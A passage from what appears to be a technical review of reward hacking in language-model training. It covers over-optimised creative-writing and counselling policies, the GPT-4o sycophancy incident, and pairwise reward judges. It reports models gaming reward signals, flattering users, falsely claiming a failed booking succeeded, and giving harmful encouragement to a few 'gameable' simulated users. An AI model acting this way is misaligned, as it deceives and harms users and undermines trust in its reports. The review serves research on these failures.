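where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. The peak gains in their experiments fit the square root of log M closely, though log M itself fits almost as well. Under the square-root law, a 41% higher peak takes roughly the square of the number of comparisons. For LitBench, that would mean going from 43,827 pairs to about 1.9 billion. These experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool and did not train a policy, so the exact rate may not carry over, but collecting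 more votes is clearly an expensive way to postpone the peak.

### Two hundred steps on LitBench

Baldo and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model already trained for chat. Each of the 200 training steps used 512 stories, 16 for each of 32 prompts from LitBench's training set. They measured quality by running EQ-Bench Creative Writing on checkpoints saved during training, with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the judge.

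The benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and fell to 54.8 by the last step, while the reward kept rising. On unseen prompts, the policy wrote about galactic matters whatever the prompt asked for.

The policy's reasoning also changed. The share of traces that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never reads the traces. GRPO reinforces everything in a successful rollout, so the mentions may have become more common only because they appeared in rollouts with high-scoring stories. Alternatively, thinking about the forum may have helped the policy write what its voters like.

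A second run, which used the remedy described below, produced a list of 15 faults that the reward model appeared to reward. Some look like exaggerated versions of what Reddit readers enjoy. Winning LitBench stories often had a twist, and one fault is a stock twist in which a stranger reveals that the hero's terrible deed secretly saved many lives. Another is raising the stakes to a cosmic scale, for example with a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent.

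Several more faults are kinds of padding, such as repeated epilogues. LitBench had balanced its pairs for length, but those stories ran to at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, and the list describes stories of more than 2,500 words. The reward model had never learned whether a story of that length was too long. Gao and colleagues blame this kind of unfamiliar text for the fall in quality.

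The list also includes garbled fragments, such as stray Chinese characters in an English sentence. *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports similar fragments in stories from a model trained against written criteria, so the problem isn't limited to training with scalar reward models.

### Writing penalties during training

The remedy, called Dynalize, keeps the reward model but subtracts points for bad habits as they appear:

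1. Every five steps, a proposer model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent stories with their reward scores. Labels show which stories scored above the average of their group, because those are the ones that training reinforces.
2. The proposer looks for a fault that the high-scoring stories share and describes it in a sentence or two, so that a judge can check for it in a single story. It needs examples from at least two prompts.
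3. A second pass discards the new penalty if an existing one already covers the same fault. Otherwise the penalty joins a list called the buffer, which gains at most one entry at a time.
4. A smaller judge model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new story against the whole buffer.
5. When none of the sampled stories shows a fault any more, its penalty leaves the buffer.

The reward for a response y to a prompt x is then

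$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that } y \text{ triggers})$$

Suppose one story gets 12.5 from the reward model but has two of the listed faults, and another gets 11.8 and has none. The faults reduce the first story's score to 11.5, so the second now ranks higher. The proposer and the buffer run in the background without delaying training, but the judge has to read every story.

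A penalty of half a point discourages a habit but doesn't forbid it. In the space example with a β of 0.1, it would leave the habit with a net advantage of half a point, and space stories would still reach 82%. A second, overlapping penalty would cancel that advantage and hold them at 3%. The second pass is meant to prevent such overlaps, but it didn't catch all of them. Two of the story penalties target excessive length, and one of those also targets repetitive plots. One of the two also left the buffer and had to be added again 20 steps after it first appeared, which suggests that a habit can come back once its penalty is gone.

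The table compares Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. The counselling scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, come from a second experiment.

| | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
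| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

Dynalize finished 5.7 points ahead of the ordinary run on stories. The ordinary run had fallen 4.1 points from its best checkpoint, so stopping it there would have cut Dynalize's lead to 1.6 points, or 3.2 if Dynalize had also been stopped at its best. Stopping at the right time requires a trustworthy measure of quality during training, which is hard to get for fiction. Dynalize's own score fell from 62.1 at its best checkpoint to 60.5 at its last, so it may have delayed over-optimisation more than it prevented it.

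The size of the gain on stories is also uncertain because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark. A policy that learns to avoid the faults GLM 5.2 listed should score higher when GLM 5.2 is the grader, whether or not readers agree that they are faults. For example, the list includes long philosophical dialogue, which some novelists have used successfully. The team checked the counselling scores with two other graders, but not the story scores. Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash regraded the same counselling conversations and gave Dynalize a late lead of 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2.

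The evidence for the reward hacking itself is much stronger, because anyone can count how many stories contain "galactic". It is hard to imagine any group of readers wanting that word in almost every story, whatever the prompt.

### The same failure in counselling

In the counselling experiment, the policy writes the next reply in a text conversation between a counsellor and a client. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the benchmark, MindEval, one language model plays 50 different patients for ten turns each, and another grades the conversations.

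Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, more than 90% of replies had at least one of the 20 faults that Dynalize had identified in its own run, and the average reply had more than four. In one conversation, a client says their irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward model alone recaps the client's week, praises them for noticing the irritation and offers a bulleted menu of exercises for a family brunch. The Dynalize policy asks what they did, said or felt as the irritation built up.

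Some faults, such as opening with "Okay", become irritating only when repeated, so a reward model given the earlier replies might start to score them lower. Baldo and colleagues tested this by letting the policy write up to four replies in a row to a simulated client, with each score based on the conversation so far. This didn't help, as MindEval scores still rose and then declined while the reward kept rising, and some of the same habits returned, including stacked questions and menus of options.

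### Repairing the reward model

The team also used the list of faults to try to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs, each comparing a high-scoring reply that had none of the listed faults with a reply that had at least one, and added them to the roughly 30,000 original training examples. A policy trained against the new reward model still over-optimised it.

About six of the new policy's fifteen faults closely resemble earlier ones, including stacked questions and restating what the client has just said. The paper describes the faults as mostly different from the old ones, and some certainly are, such as ending a conversation with a curt "Night." So the retraining seems to have left some old weaknesses in place and introduced new ones. The reward model's accuracy on its test set didn't reveal either problem, at 78.48% before the repair and 78.61% after it.

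*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text among the surface features that can sway reward models. Developers have worked on length bias for years, but correcting it can create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a wordy correct answer. An older model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove that bias, more often preferred a wrong answer to a correct but wordy one.

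The same tests found a bias towards confidence. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The reward models also gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular language models. This is a concern for creative writing because much of what readers judge is style.

Simple biases, such as length bias, can be reduced with fairly simple methods. Fein, Lamparth and their colleagues averaged the reward model's internal activations over wordy answers and over concise ones, took the difference as the "length direction", and removed that component before the model computed its score. When they used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The method didn't work for the tendency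 to side with the user, because removing that tendency also removed useful agreement.

Other repairs change the training:

- Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, gave each preference pair a new weight according to its measured effect on the bias. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, without lowering overall accuracy. It did fall on one set of safety questions, and the team traced this to a small class of training pairs.
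- Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built the score from a small number of active factors, none of which can be negative, and pushed the weights of unreliable factors towards zero. On the same hard questions, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

Duan and colleagues' test is the more relevant one because they also trained a policy against their reward model. Two experts compared 50 pairs of responses, preferring the trained policy 51% of the time and its starting model 31% of the time, with 18% ties. This is encouraging but doesn't show that resistance to hacking produced the gain, because training against an ordinary reward model often improves on the starting model too. A best-of-n test gives more direct evidence. Selecting from more responses led to hacking of an ordinary reward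 model, while their reward model kept agreeing with a gold model.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to insist on tests with a trained policy, since blocking one way to earn reward can lead the policy to another. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The responses got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect appeared without the penalty.

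They also prove that scores on a fixed set of texts can't distinguish a real repair from one that has moved the problem, because the problem arises in texts that the policy learns to write after the repair. They surveyed 30 published repair methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it. They advise training or selecting against the repaired reward model and then measuring other habits as well as the one under repair. The unchanged accuracy of the retrained counselling model fits this argument well.

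### Using several reward models

Another defence is to average the scores of several reward models, known as an ensemble, in the hope that a trick which fools one won't fool the rest. How well this works depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If J reward models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J - 1)\rho}$$

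independent ones, a standard result that Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply to this problem. With a correlation of 0.5, five reward models are worth about 1.7, and a hundred are worth just under two.

For best-of-K selection, Afrin and Shihab also give an upper bound on the quality lost to these errors. The bound grows with the square root of log K, so the possible loss rises as K increases. Five reward models with a correlation of 0.5 lower the bound by only about 23% compared with a single model. Similarly, in earlier experiments that they review, ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, especially when their members already differed before reward-model training, but did not remove mistakes that all the members shared.

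A more cautious version lowers the score when the reward models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such rules are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average runs over the possible scores and β is the price of moving away from the starting model. If two reward models give a story 2 and 0, the formula gives 0.57 at a β of 1. A very large β brings the result close to their average, 1, and a very small one brings it close to the lower score, 0. The policy therefore gains little from a story that impresses only one of them.

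This caution only works when the reward models disagree. Five reward models trained on the same Reddit votes might all give a galactic story an extra point, and the formula would then keep the whole point. Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone can't reveal an error that all of them share, so finding one requires outside evidence or further assumptions. Dynalize's proposer provides some outside evidence because it reads the stories and can criticise features that the reward model scores highly. But the proposer is also a language model and may consistently miss some problems. Afrin and Shihab recommend combining checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a separate judge. Stories have no exact test, so the second check would probably have to come from readers.

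## How rewards from user ratings made GPT-4o flatter its users

Readers are a useful second check on a reward only if they dislike the faults it encourages. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who tried the new version before release had seemed to like it, but it flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, a term that covers more than compliments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

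### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The weight on each signal affects what the model learns. The April update made several changes, including to user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT keeps from earlier conversations) and the freshness of its data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

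This can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 points below an honest one, while the user-rating signal scores it 0.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering reply scores 0.14 points lower overall, and training discourages flattery. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores 0.02 points higher overall, and training starts to encourage flattery.

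OpenAI's automated evaluations mostly looked good before release, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Some of the experts who chat with each new model before release said this one felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the experts' doubts and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

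The A/B test was a weak check on this update because its measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn better ones. A good result may have shown little more than that the training had worked.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

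### What a thumbs-up measures

A rating reflects how the user felt about a reply when they read it. If someone asks whether to leave a steady job to sell candles, they may give an enthusiastic reply a thumbs-up. If the candles aren't selling a year later, hardly anyone will go back to change the rating. The user also usually sees only one reply, so they can't compare it with a franker one.

If users give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, even a reward model that predicts those ratings perfectly will reward flattery. The galactic stories were different, because a reward model that predicted readers' choices better might have stopped rewarding them. Whether the flattery counts as reward hacking depends on what the ratings were meant to measure. They may have measured momentary satisfaction well, but OpenAI wanted a useful model, and the policy raised its reward by becoming less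 useful.

### How people rate flattering replies

To test people's reactions directly, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat some participants' behaviour as reasonable and justified, and that of the rest as unreasonable and unjustified.

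People who talked to the flattering version rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, or 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. They also said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. But they were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which 804 people read imaginary conflicts.

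*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 people. Across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher. They rated a reply lower when they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed their judgement just as much.

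These experiments probably overstate how much people prefer flattery to a balanced reply, because they compared the flattering model only with one that told people they had behaved badly. Still, even a small preference can matter in training if it recurs across many conversations.

The same research suggests that the April update worsened an existing tendency to flatter users. Eleven models, including a GPT-4o version from November 2024, well before the update, judged 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

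### Agreement in preference data

Researchers suspected that human feedback encouraged sycophancy long before the incident. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from a preference dataset published by Anthropic on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They used these features to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

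As with the stories set in space, optimisation can turn a small preference into a strong tendency. At a β of 0.1, a 56% preference for the agreeable reply would multiply its odds by 11.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the team had picked each agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 under a related reward model, while the plain correction gave no explanation. The Claude 2 reward model usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

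Optimising against this reward model increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback to what the user liked and repeated more of the user's mistakes. But when the team used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated the user's mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so user preferences can't be the only cause.

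In a newer paper from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much replies in three public datasets agreed with the user. The last column covers only moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, where agreement is least appropriate. It gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

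| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers acting as users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators do not generally prefer flattery, since their preference for agreement is weak overall and often strongest where the user is right. This seems fair for paid annotation. However, Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's ratings, because people there vote on replies to their own prompts. Its voters clearly preferred agreement even when the user's moral claim was wrong, and their overall preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes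 ones. But the two replies in an Arena comparison usually come from different models, so the more agreeable reply may also have been better in other ways.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the reward. Other language models played the users who gave the ratings. The training method, KTO, learns from single replies labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need preference pairs.

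The policy had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when a simulated therapy client wanted to hear that. In another setting, a booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. The user disliked hearing about errors, so the policy learned to claim the booking had gone through.

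The team then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The policy learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions initially included hints that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

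Tests that average over all users can miss serious harm to a small group of them. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse on the sycophancy benchmarks from Sharma and colleagues than it had before training. An A/B test could also miss the harm, since most users would notice nothing and the rest would give good ratings.

Two attempts at a remedy partly backfired:

- Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but did improve the benchmark scores.
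- Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings. The policy instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The experiment shows that a small minority of users who reward harmful advice can be enough for a policy to learn to give it to them, provided the policy can identify them. It can't show how many real people would reward such advice, because the researchers wrote the simulated users' behaviour. In a real product, memory could provide the information needed to identify these users. OpenAI says it has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage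 points across 14 models.

### How much of OpenAI's explanation outsiders can check

ChatGPT users could see the flattery that weekend. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* cites examples collected by the writers Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick, and a change in the system prompt that may have caused the behaviour. The prompt probably wasn't the only cause, because OpenAI revised it on Sunday night and still withdrew the model on Monday.

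The public preference data also make it plausible that user ratings pushed the model towards agreement, but outsiders can't check how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI has not published the weights on its reward signals, and its accounts don't identify the primary signal or give figures from the A/B test. OpenAI could test the effect by repeating the training without the thumbs-up reward and changing nothing else, but neither account reports such a run.

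OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It is also not entirely clear what was new, because the shorter account describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of training, while the longer one calls the reward based on that data an addition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time the company had added such a reward, and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

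### New tests and later models

After the incident, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with behaviour or personality block a launch, even when A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model early. With these changes in place, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April release.

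OpenAI also changed the reward for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes grading replies for sycophancy and using the grade in training, a broader approach than the Kimi K2 developers' written rule against opening praise. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the thinking version 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. The GPT-4o used for comparison dates from after the April update was withdrawn, so the improvement doesn't come simply from undoing that update.

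Models can hack a sycophancy grade like any other reward. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that reducing blatant flattery is a large improvement but warns that training against it may eventually teach models to flatter in ways people don't notice. A test whose grader is similar to the one used in training could miss the same subtle flattery. Blind ratings by people who have no stake in the conversation would be a better check.

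Later OpenAI system cards test for related problems. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests this in long conversations with simulated users who respond to the model, which should catch habits that a fixed set of messages would miss. Astra did better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was about a quarter as likely to misreport its work on coding tasks. Neither result is much evidence about ordinary flattery, because a model can praise a bad novel without making the author dependent on it or lying about its own work.

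## Comparing two texts instead of scoring one

A reward model that scores one story at a time has nothing to compare it with, just as a ChatGPT user who rates a reply has usually seen no alternative. Language models that grade this way can be very generous. *QUEST* (2026), a paper on training models to write research reports, describes a judge that marked each criterion as unmet, partly met or met. The score was close to the maximum in about half of cases, which made it hard to tell good reports from poor ones.

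Scores can also bunch at both ends of the scale. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative reward model to reason about a single response and then give a verdict, and used the probability of a favourable verdict as the score. About 42% of the scores were below 0.1 and 46% were above 0.9, because the reasoning had usually already determined the verdict. Two good stories of different quality might get 0.98 and 0.97. That gap may be only noise, but GRPO's rescaling can magnify it.

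Asking which of two stories is better removes the need for a rating scale. People answered the same question to produce the preference data.

### A judge that writes its own criteria

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, a project at Alibaba, used a generative reward model that reads two texts together. Its prompt supplies general principles, such as following instructions and staying relevant, with a description of what earns each mark. The judge then works through five steps:

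1. It writes extra criteria for this particular request.
2. It compares the two texts on every criterion.
3. It gives each criterion a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%.
4. It marks both texts on each criterion and averages the marks.
5. It outputs two final scores between 0 and 10.

The judge started as Qwen3-32B-Base. Jia and colleagues had about 30,000 pairs of texts on writing tasks and used a scalar reward model to keep the roughly 10,000 in which the preferred text scored high and well above the other. This probably removed many labelling mistakes, but it also removed the close comparisons, which matter most in training.

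For the warm start, Claude 3.5 Sonnet critiqued 1,000 of the pairs, each in both orders. Only the 500 pairs for which it picked the preferred text both times were kept. The judge was then trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward that was verifiable because the preferred text was known. The reward was 1 for scoring that text higher and −1 for scoring it lower, but a correct verdict received proportionally less if the two scores differed by less than two points.

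The finished judge picked the preferred text in only 57.5% of 1,036 pairs of creative and cultural writing, and taking a majority of eight verdicts raised its accuracy to just 59.2%. The team's scalar reward model reached 64.7%, but it had learned from 200,000 pairs, so this isn't a fair test of the two designs. The team also had to stop training the judge early because their procedure skipped pairs on which the judge's attempts were all right or all wrong, and by the later stages it was skipping more than 95% of pairs.

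### Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization

To train a policy with this judge, Jia and colleagues introduced Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO):

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as a temporary reference.
3. The judge compares each response with the reference. A response that scores higher than the reference gets 1, and any other response gets −1.
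4. The algorithm adds up these results and divides by the size of the group. If the answer is above 0.6 or below −0.6, it drops the prompt, because nearly every response won or nearly every response lost.
5. Otherwise, the 1s and −1s serve directly as the advantages, without GRPO's subtraction and division.

Suppose the policy writes five limericks, A to E, which happen to be in order from best to worst, and the random draw picks C.

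| Limerick | Its score | Score of C in the same comparison | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 6.5 | +1 |
| B | 7.0 | 6.8 | +1 |
| C (reference) | – | – | −1 |
| D | 6.0 | 6.9 | −1 |
| E | 3.0 | 7.5 | −1 |

The five results average −0.2, so the prompt stays. The update makes A and B more probable and the other three less probable. C gets −1 because it is compared with itself and so can't score higher. B gains as much as A despite winning by only 0.2 points, and D loses as much as E.

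A different reference would have given different advantages. If A is the reference, no response beats it, and the algorithm drops the prompt. If E is the reference, the other four all win, even the mediocre D. Averaged over the five possible draws, the advantages are 0.8, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.8. A single update is therefore crude, but over many updates, choosing the reference at random rewards responses according to their rank.

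### What happened to the writing

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base this way, without a warm start, on unlabelled, mostly Chinese writing requests. They called the result Writing-Zero. They also trained Writing-R1, starting from Writing-SFT, an in-house model already trained to think and follow instructions. For comparison, they trained both starting models with GRPO and the scalar reward model.

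| Model | WritingBench | In-house test | Average length | Self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 6.89 | 1.23 | | |
| + scalar reward | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| + pairwise reward (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |
| Writing-SFT | 8.56 | 3.31 | 1,251 | 125 |
| + scalar reward | 8.77 | 3.69 | | |
| + pairwise reward (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 | | |

The model with the highest WritingBench score in the table, 8.87, had begun to produce largely unreadable gibberish. WritingBench's critic model evidently gives high scores to some unusable text, which is a good reason to distrust small gains on that benchmark. The in-house test detected the problem. It uses 211 requests and a separate scalar reward model trained on people's judgements of responses to those requests.

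The scalar reward also encouraged self-explanation, passages about how well the model's text meets the request. These passages made up 22% of the scalar-trained model's output, 10% of Writing-SFT's, and 4% of Writing-Zero's. Writing-Zero's responses were also about a third shorter than the scalar-trained model's.

Jia and colleagues don't give these counts for Writing-R1, but one of their examples suggests that it still has the habit. A user asks for a farewell card for a cat of fifteen years. The scalar-trained model writes four versions and adds notes on their design. Writing-R1 improves on this by writing a single poem, but it still adds five numbered notes explaining the poem's merits.

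People compared the outputs on 166 requests. They judged Writing-R1 better than Writing-SFT on 47, worse on 13 and about the same on the rest, so the training clearly helped. They judged Writing-R1 better than the scalar-trained version on 28 and worse on 18. If readers had no preference, a split at least this favourable would occur about 9% of the time. The two versions also differ in the reward model and the algorithm, so we can't tell from this result which one mattered.

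### Accurate judges and good teachers

Oddly, the less accurate reward model trained the better writer. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar mismatch among pairwise judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large "gold" model set the standard of quality, and smaller judges learned to predict its choices. The gold model here was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on LitBench's votes. Some of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first.

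The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings they produced worse policies. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a peak rating of 961. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. Partly trained reasoning judges sometimes produced better policies than fully trained ones did.

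The model that produced these ratings gives verdicts without written critiques, so it may favour policies trained by judges that do the same. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, and a small follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive. Still, the experiment provides little evidence that a written critique improves the training signal.

### RRC

BRPO records only whether a response beat one reference, so a narrow winner gets the same reward as the best response in the group. Wang and colleagues keep more of the ranking in two alternative ways. In self-competitive ranking, the judge compares every pair in the group, and a response earns 0.1 for each win. In anchor-guided ranking, a fixed model writes a set of reference responses, called anchors, before training begins. Each response in the group then earns 0.1 for every anchor it beats.

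Comparing every pair can reveal cycles. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair of three poems. It prefers A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. Each poem has one win, so all three get the same reward, and GRPO gets no training signal from them. To break such ties, Wang and colleagues look for the order that contradicts the fewest votes, known as the Kemeny rule. The order A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes, and every other order contradicts more. This order gives A two wins, B one and C none. In practice, they use a faster approximation that settles the most lopsided pairs first. Leaving out the ordering step lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

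The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same warm-start examples and prompts that Bhaskar and colleagues used. The reward models learned from 40,500 human preferences, and the generative reward models also learned from people's written reasons for those preferences. The table shows results for the runs that used thinking and 8-billion-parameter reward models.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | Training time |
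|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 8.2 hours |
| Judge's probability as a score | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 10.5 hours |
| All pairs | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 13.2 hours |
| All pairs, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 15.2 hours |
| Eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 10.6 hours |
| Eight anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 11.8 hours |

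The WildBench scores here run from 0 to 100 and come from grading each response alone, so they aren't comparable with those of Bhaskar and colleagues.

The third row is the most useful comparison because that method also compares each response with a reference, but turns the verdict into a probability instead of counting wins. Extra computing doesn't explain the gap, which remained with a smaller judge and an equal number of judge calls. In that test, the probability method scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4 for all pairs and 35.8 for anchors.

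Developers of rival methods have since tested RRC and also found that ranking responses works better than scoring each one alone. In *MatrixReward* (2026), RRC's all-pairs version beat the best single-score method by an average of 5.7 points across four benchmarks. MatrixReward's own method fell from 63.0 to 57.9 when it scored responses separately instead of comparing them. *RankBuffer* (2026) found RRC's all-pairs version to be the strongest existing ranking method. RankBuffer's own ranking method did about as well as RRC's and beat the best single-score method by 3.8 points on average, but by only 1.1 on WritingBench. The same Qwen model supplied the rewards and graded all four of RankBuffer's benchmarks, which probably inflates the gains.

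*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) concludes that models that read two responses together generalise less well at predicting preferences than models that read one. It suggests this is because judging two texts together is harder and such pairs are rarer in a language model's original training data.

### UniCreative

Jia and colleagues' judge writes its criteria after reading both texts, so the criteria could favor one of them. In *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a critic model writes the criteria from the prompt alone. For a message of good wishes on the wedding of a friend's daughter, the critic listed emotional resonance, originality, brevity, cultural fit and beauty of language. A second model then uses the prompt and the criteria to pick the better of two texts.

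Wei and colleagues trained this judge on 43,000 LitBench pairs and 6,000 pairs of Chinese greetings, swapping the two texts half the time so that position gave no clue to the winner. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 80.7% on LitBench, slightly above the 78% of LitBench's own best model. Wei and colleagues don't report results for a version without the criteria, so it is unclear how much the criteria helped.

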